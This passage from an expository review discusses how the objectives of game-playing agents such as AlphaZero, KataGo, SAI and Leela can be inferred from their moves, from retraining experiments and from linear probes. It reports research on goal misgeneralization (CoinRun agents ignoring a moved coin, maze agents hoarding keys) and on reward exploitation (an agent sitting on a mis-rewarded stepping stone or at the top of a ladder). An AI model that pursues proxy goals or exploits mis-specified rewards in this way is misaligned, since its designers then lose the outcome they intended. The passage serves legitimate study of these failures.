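Watching the agent learn may not help either. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared a learner that receives these shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with matching estimates of each action's value. For several learning algorithms, the two make the same updates throughout training, and for a broad class of methods for choosing actions, their behaviour is indistinguishable. In chess, an agent rewarded for captures, with those rewards later cancelled, can behave exactly like one that starts with the estimate that material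 helps it win.

### Liking material and using it to predict a win

Without the refund, a hypothetical agent, the collector, maximises its expected result plus 0.05 for each point of material by which it leads at the end of the game. A second agent, the predictor, maximises only the expected result and treats material as evidence about who will win. The invented numbers below show what each agent would do if its estimates of the expected result were exact. Results are on AlphaZero's scale from −1 to +1.

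| Position | Options (expected result, final material lead) | Predictor | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended enemy knight | Take it (0.3, +3) or leave it (0, 0) | Takes it | Takes it |
| Unsound knight sacrifice | Sacrifice (−0.4, −3) or decline (0, 0) | Declines | Declines |
| Queen sacrifice that forces checkmate | Sacrifice (1, −9) or draw (0, 0) | Sacrifices | Sacrifices |
| Long-term knight sacrifice | Sacrifice (0.2, −3) or decline (0.1, 0) | Sacrifices | Declines |
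| Game already won | Checkmate now (1, +5) or take the queen first (1, +14) | No preference | Takes the queen |

The collector, whose objective includes material, gives up a knight only if this improves its expected result by more than 0.15. The most spectacular sacrifices are poor evidence that an agent values only the result, because they improve the expected result enough that the collector would play them too. The long-term sacrifices that Sadler and Regan describe in AlphaZero's games are more informative, since their benefits are harder to see and often smaller.

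Each sacrifice an agent makes limits how much it can value material for its own sake. An agent that gives up three points of material to gain 0.1 in expected result can't value a point at more than about 0.033. No number of sacrifices can show that this value is exactly zero, but a very small value would hardly affect play.

A refusal is harder to interpret, because a predictor whose value estimate overrates material by 0.05 per point would also decline the long-term sacrifice, even though its objective doesn't reward material. For the same reason, the weights that researchers have measured on material in AlphaZero's value estimates don't show by themselves that its objective rewards material. More search can separate the two cases. Once enough lines reach the end of the game, the predictor starts to accept the sacrifice, while the collector still counts the lost knight.

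### Whether the behaviour has a goal at all

Before asking which goal an agent has, we can ask whether a goal explains its behaviour better than a fixed routine. Laurent Orseau and two co-authors proposed a way to compare these explanations in 2018. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, restate it with two sums:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), over possible goals R

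p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), over possible routines d

Here τ is the observed sequence of actions, and η is the weight given to each goal or routine before seeing any behaviour. The behaviour looks like that of an agent pursuing a goal if the first sum is larger, and like that of a device following a routine if the second is larger.

Langosco and colleagues tried this on a small grid where each possible goal was to reach a particular square. One simulated walker always reached the goal square wherever it was, and another kept going to where the goal used to be. The method gave each a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. It gave a probability of about 0.07 to a walker that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The method therefore detected purposeful behaviour even when the purpose was wrong.

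This scheme would be hard to apply to a chess program because it needs a weighted list of possible goals, and the calculation soon becomes infeasible in large environments. Langosco and colleagues add that systems with several agents don't fit naturally into it, which is awkward for a two-player game.

A more basic problem is that every deterministic behaviour is the only optimal one for some combination of a goal and a belief about the environment that could be attributed to the system. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves this using the contrived belief that any departure from what the system actually does would permanently ruin its chances of reaching the goal. Given such a belief, a program that moves its leftmost piece every turn would count as perfectly rational.

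An observer can reasonably give contrived goals very little weight in advance, but the conclusion then depends partly on the observer's judgement about which goals are plausible. McGregor and colleagues doubt that their own contrived belief would usefully explain a real agent, and say their framework can't yet rank one attribution above another.

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the environment is known, but a chess program's moves also depend on its predictions about its opponent. If a program declines a sound sacrifice, its objective may favour keeping the knight, or it may overestimate how well its opponent would defend. The second explanation is a serious possibility for AlphaZero, because its value estimates come from games against itself.

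### Moving the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. Their moves during training were consistent with pursuing either the coin or the end of the level, so no observer could have told which it was.

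The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged enemies competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what training rewarded. The agents missed the coin a little less often than agents that couldn't see it would have, so they may not have been completely indifferent to it.

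"Reach the end of the level" was still ambiguous, because the agents might have been heading for the wall there or just moving right. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent passed through it and kept going right all 114 times it got that far. But its value estimate was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to that estimate. The agent's moves and its value estimate thus suggested different goals, neither of which was the coin. This resembles the disagreement between policy and value estimate that Grupen and colleagues found in noughts and crosses. The CoinRun agent had no search to combine the two, so its policy alone determined where it went.

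Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the problem. AlphaZero's self-play games contain many positions in which the side with less material wins, so it has had at least some chance to learn that having more material doesn't always lead to winning. We can't tell from the CoinRun result whether AlphaZero saw enough of these positions, or the right kinds.

A closer parallel to chess is a maze game in which the agent needs keys to open chests and is rewarded only for opening chests. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. The agent had come to pursue keys for their own sake rather than as a means to the reward, as the collector pursues material.

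Marklund and colleagues give an example of how harmful this confusion can be. An agent moves between a waiting area with a reward of 0, a stepping stone with a reward of −1 and a goal with a reward of 20. From the stepping stone it can stay put or go on to the goal, which sends it back to the waiting area. Suppose each attempt to leave the waiting area has a 1% chance of success. Always moving on then earns about 0.19 per step. If the designer mistakenly sets the stepping stone's reward to 1, staying there earns 1 per step, while moving on earns only about 0.21. The agent therefore stays, and by the original reward it loses 1 on every step, the worst possible outcome.

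Something similar happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where another program had learned the agent's reward function. Marklund and colleagues recount that the agent stayed at the top of a ladder it was supposed to use to reach a key. The same problem could arise in chess, where a win ends the game but a material lead can last for many moves. A program rewarded on every move for being ahead could do best by postponing checkmate, at least until the drawing rules stopped it.

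### When the observer picks the wrong categories

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently because it relied on colour more than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated this preference in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* by training over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze.

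At first the agents behaved the same way, and most of them strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the researchers made the line green, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem. The agents' training differed only in the random seed, which set their initial networks and their training levels.

The explanation is that the agents receive an image as separate grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Yellow is red and green combined, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either grid. On a black background, an agent that relies on the green grid can't see a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek offered agents a red line and a green line on a black background, about as many preferred red as green, and many had no strong preference. An agent's preference between these two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in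 how strongly agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so something else also mattered.

The description "It prefers colour to shape" predicted the first results well, but it relied on categories that made sense to people. When experts call a chess program greedy for space, their description could have the same limitation. The experiment also shows that one trained network may not be typical. Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. An expert who had studied only that agent might have mistaken its quirk for a result of the training objective.

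### Observations that narrow the candidates

The most direct approach is to find situations where the candidate aims favour different choices, as they did when the coin was moved. For material, these are sacrifices with a modest benefit and won positions where the program can either finish the game or collect more pieces. In won positions, an immediate checkmate is evidence against the collector, but taking the queen first fits both agents, because the predictor has no reason to avoid it. For sacrifices, researchers need a reliable estimate of the result from a source other than the program under test, because that program's own errors could look like preferences.

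Researchers can also reduce the ambiguity about rewards by varying the circumstances. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) notes that earlier studies did this by combining behaviour from several tasks. For a chess program, researchers could vary the opponent, the starting position and the amount of search. If a habit appears only against strong opponents, they may be provoking it, like the early queen in Cummins's example. The ambiguity from payments with refunds would remain after every such change, because they leave the best play the same in any environment.

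Retraining with a different random seed or reward can test whether a preference comes from the training objective. But some differences may never show up in play, and finding them requires looking inside the program. In CoinRun, for example, the agent's value estimate peaked at the wall, but the agent never stopped there, so the peak wasn't visible in its moves.

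## Experiments that change the objective or hold it fixed

If a program's style comes from its training objective, changing the objective should change the style, and separately trained copies with the same objective should play alike. Programmers have tried both in Go and chess, often for practical reasons, such as building an engine that teaches good endgames or avoids early draws.

### Why a program gives up points in a won game

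AlphaGo often beat people by only a few points, after late moves that reduced its lead. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2020), in *Derived Metrics for the Game of Go*, recall that players first took these "slack" moves for mistakes, but later realised that a network trained only on wins and losses doesn't favour efficient moves once a win is secure.

Suppose a program can choose between a move that wins 99% of the time, with an average final lead of 2 points, and one that wins 97% of the time, with an average lead of 20. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the first move is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 and the second 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94. A program rewarded only for winning plays the first. If each point of the lead earns an extra 0.005, the totals become 0.99 and 1.04, and the program plays the second. It switches to the second move once a point is worth more than about 0.002.

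An observer could call a program calm for giving up 18 points to raise its chance of winning by two percentage points, and the word would describe behaviour that the objective favours. "Careless" fits when the program chooses between two moves that both win practically every time. The objective then barely distinguishes between them, so the choice depends on the policy or on small errors in the value estimate.

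Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, show how quickly a point loses its importance. They model the chance of winning as

ρ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α + x)))

where α is the player's expected lead, x is any number of bonus points added to it, and β is larger when the lead is more certain. The slope of this curve is βρ(1 − ρ). In an even game, one more point adds about 0.25β to the chance of winning. At 99% it adds about 0.01β, which is 25 times less and easily lost among the network's errors.

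Egri-Nagy and Törmänen say this "safe play mode" starts at a win rate of roughly 98%. In an online game where they suspected White of using an AI, White's moves were almost perfect until the win rate reached 98% at move 86. After that White played less sharply, but the win rate did not fall. Strong players can often notice this change, which is a real pattern even if they explain it wrongly.

### Rewarding the margin

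KataGo, the Go program that later approved of AlphaGo's move 37, has a reward for score as well as for winning. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, explains that he added it to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for playing with a handicap. Its search maximises the result, +1 or −1, plus

u = c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀) / b)

Here x is the final margin, x₀ is the margin the network predicts when the search begins, and b is the width of the board. The weight c was 0.5 for the first two days of KataGo's main training run and 0.4 after that.

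The arctangent is steep near zero and flattens out further away. On a full board with c at 0.4, finishing 10 points above the predicted margin adds about 0.12, while going from 50 points above it to 60 adds only 0.014. KataGo therefore benefits from taking likely gains but gets little extra from gambling on a huge one. The term stays between −0.4 and 0.4, so any win is worth at least 0.6 and any loss at most −0.6.

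In the example above, suppose KataGo predicted a lead of 2 points before moving. If we ignore the uncertainty in the margins, the safe move is still worth 0.98, while the other is worth 0.94 + 0.19 = 1.13, so KataGo would choose the move with the larger lead.

According to Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, programs that estimate the score, such as KataGo, fixed the problem of slack moves. Wu did not measure how much KataGo's reward for score contributed to this. One of his comparison runs removed the training in predicting scores and ownership of the board, which slowed KataGo's learning, but no run removed only the reward for score.

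Morandin and colleagues' program SAI allows a cleaner comparison because they could change its objective without retraining the network. Its search normally uses ρ(0), the chance of winning the actual game. In other settings, it averages ρ over a range of imaginary penalties that bring a won game closer to even, where extra points matter again. Two numbers between 0 and 1, λ and μ, set the ends of that range. With both at 0, the search maximizes only the chance of winning, while with both at 1, it treats every position as even, so it plays for every point. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) had earlier proposed such agents for a 7 by 7 board.

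Morandin and colleagues tested three strong SAI networks on a 9-by-9 board. The table gives their average results as White against a much weaker network.

| Setting | Games won | Average margin when winning |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0, μ = 0 | 97.2% | 7.5 points |
| λ = 1, μ = 0 | 96.5% | 16.6 points |
| λ = 1, μ = 0.5 | 85.2% | 28.9 points |
| λ = 1, μ = 1 | 80.8% | 31.2 points |

The first change more than doubled the margin with almost no loss of wins, while the later ones gained more points but lost more games. Greedy settings reduced wins far more against an equal opponent. Playing Black against themselves, the networks won 30% of games with the win-only setting and less than 1% with λ at 1 and μ at 0.5. When SAI used that greedy setting only in positions where it was already the favourite, it won 27%.

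Human judges noticed the difference too. Morandin and colleagues took 20 games that SAI had won with λ at 1 and μ at 0, and 20 that Leela Zero, a strong Go program that plays only to win, had won against the same weak opponent. Two strong amateurs independently scored the shuffled games without knowing which program had won them. They found no suboptimal moves by the winner in 18 of SAI's games, compared with 11 of Leela Zero's. The average winning margin was 16.0 points for SAI and 6.3 for Leela Zero.

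Leela Zero is a different program from SAI, so this comparison alone can't show that the objective caused the difference. But SAI's average margin with the win-only setting was 7.5, close to Leela Zero's. So the same network produced either kind of play depending on what its search maximised, as the objective account predicts.

A small margin is also poor evidence of a close game. With its win-only setting, SAI beat Oh Chimin, a Korean amateur of professional strength, by 2.5 points. It then beat him again after conceding 2 points, and again after conceding 4. SAI's evaluations suggest that it had been giving away points from about move 20 of the first game.

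### What a draw is worth in chess

Chess has no margin of victory, but the designers of a chess agent must decide how much a draw is worth. Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains that AlphaZero counted a draw as half a win, as Leela did until July 2019. Since then, Leela's networks have predicted the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately.

These predictions distinguish positions that would get the same single-number evaluation. In one drawn game from a computer championship, Stockfish's evaluation was exactly level from move 22 on. Until about move 50, Leela predicted good winning chances for both sides and put the probability of a draw below one half. In another drawn game, Leela predicted a near-certain draw from early on.

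Suppose a player must choose between these two moves:

| Move | Win | Draw | Loss | Score if a draw is worth 0.5 | Score if a draw is worth 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 45% | 20% | 35% | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Quiet | 25% | 65% | 10% | 0.575 | 0.445 |

The quiet move is better if a draw is worth half a win, but the sharp move is better if a draw is worth only 0.3 of a win. The two moves are equally good when 0.45 + 0.2d = 0.25 + 0.65d, where d is the value of a draw, which gives d ≈ 0.44. A small change in the reward can therefore make an agent that plays solid moves choose risky ones instead.

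Leela's developers introduced a setting of this kind in March 2020. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) reports that the setting had little effect on the openings Leela chose. The setting also did poorly in Armageddon, where a draw counts as a win for Black, because White has too little chance of beating a strong modern engine from the starting position. The small effect on openings may have a similar explanation. If every sound opening leads mostly to draws, changing the value of a draw changes all their scores by about the same amount.

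The 2023 version added a different setting, called contempt, which specifies how much weaker Leela's opponent is. Leela adjusts its predictions of a win, a draw and a loss accordingly, and a draw can still be worth 0.5. In the example, suppose a weaker opponent turns ten percentage points of the sharp move's losses into wins, but only five of the quiet move's. The sharp move then scores higher, at 0.65 to 0.625. Contempt has changed the value estimates but not the objective. An observer who saw only the move could not tell whether the objective or the estimates had changed, because the same behaviour can fit many rewards.

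Grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who co-wrote the book on AlphaZero's games, tried contempt on a well-known opening, the Semi-Slav. Sadler (2024), in *Getting Leela to analyse and play in the style you want!*, describes telling Leela that White was rated 2700 and Black 2300. After a long search, Leela recommended pushing the pawn in front of its king's knight two squares on move five, where Black can simply take it. Sadler then played Black in three games against Leela with the same setting and lost them all. Engines usually steer such a risky position back towards equality, as Stockfish and Komodo did when he gave them positions from the same line, but he found that Leela kept "the tension at a maximum level" until he made a mistake.

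Sadler knew the setting before he described the play, and Stockfish and Komodo differ from Leela in more than contempt. A better comparison would have been Leela with contempt switched off, playing from the same positions. The pawn push, however, doesn't depend on his impressions. One reader reported reproducing the result only after switching to the "correct Network file", the one Sadler had used, which suggests that the setting and the network together produced the style.

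Contempt affects play only through the search and doesn't change the policy, so Leela's developers advise examining at least 10,000 positions per move. Sadler's opponent examined 100,000. In *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler*, he points out that the setting is based on the assumption that wild play works best against weaker opponents, which isn't always true. A negative contempt value produces solid openings for use against stronger opponents.

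Contempt can't correct a network's misjudgements, though. Leela's developers also wanted it to play without some of its pieces, to give human opponents a chance. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that with ordinary networks and contempt, Leela's play deteriorated quickly as it started with less material. It played worst without bishops, neglecting weaknesses in its pawns as if the bishops were still there to guard them.

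### The same reward, trained again

The opposite experiment keeps the reward and trains the program afresh. McGrath and colleagues compared four AlphaZero runs that differed only in their random seed. They looked at the Ruy Lopez, an opening in which White's third move brings a bishop out to b5. Black's main replies are 3...a6, which attacks the bishop with a pawn, and 3...Nf6, the Berlin Defence, which attacks a pawn in the centre. After a million training steps, the four policies gave these probabilities:

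| Training run | 3...Nf6 | 3...a6 |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| Run 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| Run 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Run 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% |

McGrath and colleagues, who include Kramnik, see no major theoretical difference between the two moves. Kramnik made the Berlin Defence fashionable, so an expert who had seen only run 2 could have concluded that AlphaZero shared his taste, while one who had seen only run 1 could have concluded that it preferred tradition. A reader could use either description to predict that run's policy well, but would learn nothing from it about the objective.

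Self-play can preserve such a preference once it exists. Wu notes that if all moves have the same value, the search visits them roughly in proportion to the policy's probabilities. The policy then trains on a copy of itself, so nothing pushes it back towards an even split. Morandin and colleagues mention a general belief that programs like Leela Zero tend to settle on fixed opening sequences that may be slightly suboptimal.

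SAI's two training runs also ended with different favourite openings, one starting on the 4-4 point and the other in the centre of the board, at 5-5. Yet both estimated that White needs 7 points of compensation for moving second. The runs also differed in network size and amount of search, so chance may not be the only cause of the different openings. But they show that two programs can give a game the same value and still choose different moves.

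### How close is near-equal?

The search formula gives a rough idea of how much better a move must be to overcome a habit. In run 1, the policy gave 3...a6 a probability of 0.892 and 3...Nf6 a probability of 0.055. If we set the constant k to 1 and ignore all other moves, the two receive equal numbers of visits after 800 simulations when

Q(Nf6) − Q(a6) = (0.892 − 0.055) · √800 / 401 ≈ 0.06

The number 401 is half the simulations plus one. If the advantage of 3...Nf6 is smaller than 0.06 (three percentage points of expected score), it still gets fewer visits and the agent plays its habitual move. After 100,000 simulations, an advantage of about 0.005 is enough for 3...Nf6 to be played.

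The difference in value between moves gives a practical way to separate style that comes from the objective from style that comes from habit. When one move is better than the others by more than a certain margin, the objective and the value estimate determine the choice, and agents trained on the same reward should mostly agree. Within that margin, their habits can differ with little effect on the result. Slack endgame moves reflect the objective when they make a win safer, and habit when every move wins.

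Exploration noise also adds patterns. During training, KataGo's starting move probabilities are 75% policy and 25% random noise, and most of the moves that the noise boosts are bad. AlphaZero's procedure counts the visits to these moves in the policy's training target, so the network learns to give bad moves some probability. Wu removed the extra visits from the target, and the policy then gave less probability to many bad moves near the edge of the board. When a raw policy favours odd edge moves, the cause may therefore be training noise.

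The same noise affected AlphaZero's openings. McGrath and colleagues measured how evenly three of the runs spread their probability over White's 20 possible first moves. The entropy was between 2.76 and 3.02 bits, equivalent to about seven or eight equally likely moves. They attribute the small probabilities left on poor moves to the noise and to the random choice of some moves in training games. Sampling first moves from AlphaZero's policy would produce more adventurous openings than its search would choose.

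### A team trained to differ

Differences between seeds arise by accident. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, produced them deliberately by training a team of ten AlphaZero players. All ten shared one network, which received the player's number as an extra input. Player 0 was rewarded only for the result of the game. The others received

r = λ · (game result) + (1 − λ) · r_d

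where λ sets the balance and r_d is a reward for playing differently from the most similar teammate. To compute it, the researchers recorded ψ, the average over a player's games of where each piece stood and whether castling was still possible. If φ describes the current position in the same terms, player i's reward relative to its nearest teammate j is

r_d = (1 − (D/ℓ)³) · φ · (ψᵢ − ψⱼ)

D is the distance between the two averages, and ℓ is the distance the designers wanted. While D is less than ℓ, player i gets more reward in positions that are typical of it and unusual for j. When D equals ℓ, the reward is zero, so the player can concentrate on winning. When D exceeds ℓ, the reward changes sign and pushes the two averages back together, which keeps players from becoming weaker just to be different. These rewards are not cancelled at the end of the game, so they can change which move is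 best.

The players developed recognisable habits. Player 2 tended to castle early, while player 3 tended to castle later and occasionally on the queen's side. Player 5 often advanced the pawn in front of its king's knight one square and put a bishop behind it. In eight popular openings, the team chose various moves that grandmasters also play, though they play some of them rarely.

Despite these habits, most of the team's players were stronger than an ordinary AlphaZero with the same training budget, as measured in matches from 74 opening positions. Player 0 was the best overall, about 30 Elo points stronger than the ordinary AlphaZero, but it was not the best in any single opening. Choosing the player with the best record in each opening raised the advantage to about 50 points.

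The players' moves varied more with a moderate amount of search than with very little or a great deal. Zahavy and colleagues counted how many different moves the ten players chose in each of 3,233 opening positions. The average was 1.26 with one simulation, 2.45 with 400 and 1.65 with 100,000. With one simulation the policy alone decides the move, so the players' policies usually had the same favourite. Most of the variety emerged in the search, which also used the diversity reward. The drop at 100,000 fits the idea that deeper search leaves less room for style, but the players had trained with 400 simulations, and Zahavy and colleagues suggest that their diversity may simply have been fitted to that number.

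Zahavy and colleagues also gave the team five sets of chess puzzles, including many that engines fail to solve. All the players searched each position, and a rule based on their value estimates picked one answer. In the largest training run, the team solved 9% more than player 0 on a set collected by computer chess enthusiasts. On the other four sets, it gained less than 2%, and on one of those it did slightly worse. In smaller runs, teams of five players gained 11% on the enthusiasts' set and 7% on a set from the website Lichess. On the Lichess puzzles, a varied team also beat player 0 when player 0 had the same number of separate attempts, so the gain did not come only from making more attempts.

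Nine of the ten players had a modified objective, so their differences can't show what the original objective leaves undetermined. Three ordinary AlphaZero runs with different seeds can, and they solved more puzzles when combined by the same kind of rule than one of them did alone. Agents with identical rewards therefore differ by chance in which difficult positions they can solve, as well as in their choice of opening.

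Training experience mattered even more. On a set of 53 puzzles built around positions that engines misjudge, an ordinary AlphaZero solved fewer than 4%. When Zahavy and colleagues started some of its self-play games from those positions, it solved 96%, even though they didn't show it the answers and still rewarded only the result of the game.

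## Probing chess, Go and Hex networks for human concepts

Retraining an agent shows how its moves depend on its reward, but not what its network computes before it picks a move. Sadler and Regan describe AlphaZero taking squares away from the enemy king. Its network may have developed a concept of this during training, or it may choose the same moves without one. Researchers usually investigate this with linear probes.

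### Building a probe

To probe AlphaZero's network, McGrath and colleagues picked 100,000 games at random from ChessBase, an archive of human games, and removed duplicate positions. They then ran positions from these games through the network and recorded the 16,384 activations at the end of each layer.

For each position they also calculated the value of every concept, which they defined as any function that turns a position into a number. Having both bishops, for example, is scored as 1 or 0, while mobility is scored on a continuous scale. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8 (the version in the AlphaZero games that Sadler and Regan studied), because its handwritten evaluation already contains formulas for features such as king safety and threats. McGrath and colleagues wrote another 116 themselves, for features such as forks (attacks on two pieces at once) and details of pawn structure.

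A probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so its prediction is g(z) = w·z + b, where z is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. The researchers chose the weights that minimised

(1/N) Σ (w·zₙ + b − cₙ)² + λ(‖w‖₁ + |b|)

Here cₙ is the true value of the concept in position n, and N is the number of training positions, usually 100,000. The first term is the average squared error. In the second term, ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and λ sets how heavily to penalise them. The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, so the probe uses only a small share of the activations. Without it, a probe with 16,384 weights could fit patterns that exist only by chance in the training positions.

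They then scored the probe on 30,000 positions that it had not trained on:

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c̄ is the average value of the concept. Suppose that the true values in three positions are 1, 2 and 6, and the probe predicts 1.5, 2 and 5. The squared errors add up to 1.25, and the squared distances from the average of 3 add up to 14, so r² is about 0.91. A probe that always predicted 3 would score 0. For concepts with yes-or-no answers, the researchers rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect record scores 1.

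Each concept had its own probe at each of the network's twenty layers, and the probing was repeated on copies of the network saved during training. The network stayed fixed while the probes trained.

A probe can score highly even if the network has learned nothing, because the board position already determines every concept on the list. One control therefore applied the same regression to the network's raw input. The number of knights, for example, can be counted from the input, so a probe that counts them in layer 10 is not evidence of learning. Another control replaced the concept with random numbers, which the probes could not predict. McGrath and colleagues could also compare each result with the same network before training, when its weights were random.

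With these controls, the score measures how much training has made a concept easier to read from the network's activations. A network can't add information about a position, but it can rearrange that information so that a weighted sum of its activations reveals the concept. Similarly, a photograph with its pixels scrambled contains as much information as the original but is much harder to understand.

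### What the probes found in AlphaZero

In networks trained for at least 64,000 steps, the probes predicted Stockfish's total score, which combines all its handwritten features, with an r² above 0.75 after ten layers. Early in training the probes could barely predict the score, and their accuracy began to improve substantially only after 16,000 steps. Many other concepts became detectable at around 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's opening play was also changing fastest.

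In the trained network, most scores rose through the early layers and levelled off by about the tenth. But the score for whether the opponent threatened checkmate on the next move kept rising throughout the network. The network therefore seems to compute some consequences of the opponent's moves before any search begins.

Two other Stockfish features, the overall threat score and imbalance, became harder to read in the later layers. Imbalance adjusts the value of material for particular combinations of pieces, such as a pair of bishops. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network may use this information in an intermediate step and then discard it, or may store it in a form too complex for a linear probe. The probes may also have predicted the overall threat score poorly because the network and Stockfish weigh threats differently, since they could read specific threats, such as a possible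 capture of the queen, quite accurately.

The probes could never read some concepts, a disproportionate number of which concerned pawns. AlphaZero may still represent pawn structure in a way the probes missed. A board usually has more pawns than other pieces, so a pawn concept may depend on activations for many squares, and the penalty on weights discourages a probe from using them all. The same problem could affect other concepts that depend on location. If the network marks a queen in danger at the queen's current square, a probe limited to a few weights may cover only the squares where queens are most often in danger.

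The researchers also examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score made its largest errors, about one in 2,000. In all 12 of these where the probe's prediction favoured White more than Stockfish's score did, White could take Black's queen, often halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish's formula can ignore this because its search continues until such an exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle, so its network needs to allow for the capture. These errors probably reflect a real difference between the programs. The researchers also say that this was the first combination of concept, layer and training step they tried, which makes it less likely that they found the pattern only by searching through many combinations.

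Another problem is that a probe may score well by detecting something that merely correlates with the concept. Suppose that exposed kings in human games usually occur with queens still on the board and pawns missing from the king's side. A probe could then predict king safety fairly well from the queens and pawns alone. Testing it on new positions from the same archive would not reveal this, because the same correlation holds there.

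### Concepts and moves in Hex

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) compared what an AlphaZero-style agent's network encodes with how the agent plays the board game Hex on a 9-by-9 board. In Hex, two players take turns filling hexagonal cells, and each tries to build an unbroken chain between their own two sides of the board. There are no captures or draws. The study used nine concepts from guides for human players. One is the bridge, a pair of pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can fill the other, so the pieces are effectively connected.

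The researchers generated 2,500 boards for each concept. In the boards without the concept, they moved the relevant pieces to random places so that a probe could not detect the concept by counting pieces. As a control, they scrambled the cells of every board in the same way, which preserved the information but made the positions meaningless in Hex. For most concepts, probes trained on the ordinary boards were substantially more accurate than probes trained on the scrambled ones. The difference was small for two concepts at the edges of the board, which can take so few forms that a probe could recognise them even after scrambling.

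Lovering and colleagues then built 100 test positions per concept in which the agent had to use the concept to win. By the end of training, it could do so for all the concepts that help a player connect. Its moves in these tests began to improve before probe accuracy did. They conclude that a concept appears first in the search, and that the network learns it later by learning to predict the search's choices.

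This order fits the way AlphaZero trains, but "discovers a concept" may be too strong. In these tests one player is about to complete a chain, so the search can often reach the end of the game and find from the rules which moves win. It could pass without anything like the idea of a bridge. Lovering and colleagues note that an agent could pass all the tests by blocking a chain that is about to win. They did not check whether failing to recognise a concept on a particular board led to a mistake there.

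The agent was weaker on dead cells, which can't affect the result whichever player fills them. Playing in one wastes a move, yet the fully trained agent did so in 25% of the tests. The probes also detected dead cells less accurately than the helpful patterns. The training objective probably gave the agent little reward for recognizing dead cells, just as it gave AlphaGo little reward for avoiding slack moves in won games. A concept that matters to human players can therefore be missing or only weakly represented in a strong agent.

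Probes detected a concept best in the final layers if using it would win the game immediately, and in the middle layers if its benefits came later. Probing only the last layer would have missed much of what the network encodes about long-term plans, which descriptions of style are usually about.

### Concepts taken from Go commentary

Experts often use terms that nobody has managed to turn into a formula, such as "sente" in Go, which roughly means the initiative. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) tried to get around this by probing for the words themselves. They collected about 10,000 games that volunteer reviewers had annotated for weaker players, then trained probes to predict from a Go network's activations which of 30 common Go terms a comment contained. They did the same with 60 ordinary English words for comparison.

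One of the two probed networks had learned to imitate moves from 228,000 games and played at the level of a good amateur. The other, ELF OpenGo, had learned by reinforcement, like AlphaGo Zero. Each score below is the chance that a word's probe ranks a random position whose comment contains that word higher than one whose comment doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Word in the comment | Meaning | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
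|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Fuseki | The opening | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Ko | Repeated capture and recapture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Wall | Row of adjacent stones | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Cut | Move that separates two groups | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Force | Require an immediate reply | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Opponents | Ordinary English word | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Go terms were more predictable than ordinary words overall, and more predictable from the trained imitation network than from an untrained copy. But probes can also predict the English word "opponents" (last row), which is of no use to either network. Tomlin and colleagues suggest that this is because reviewers tend to write it in positions that also involve Go concepts. Probes may predict some Go terms for similarly indirect reasons. A probe could do well on "fuseki", for example, just by detecting that the board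 is nearly empty.

The comments also limit the scores, because reviewers mention things that never happened on the board and leave out what both players can see. When the researchers replaced comments with rules that detect walls, cuts, eyes and ladders directly, average scores rose from about 0.7 to above 0.95. Probes work best on these simple patterns in the early layers and on the reviewers' terms in the later ones. Tomlin and colleagues take this to mean that the later layers encode more abstract ideas, closer to the ones people write about.

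The two networks had very similar scores, with a correlation of 0.97 across words, although one was trained to match other players' moves and the other to win. Part of this similarity must come from the comments, since a word reviewers use inconsistently is hard to predict from any network. Even so, these probes reveal very little about which objective a network was trained on.

### King safety in Stockfish's neural network

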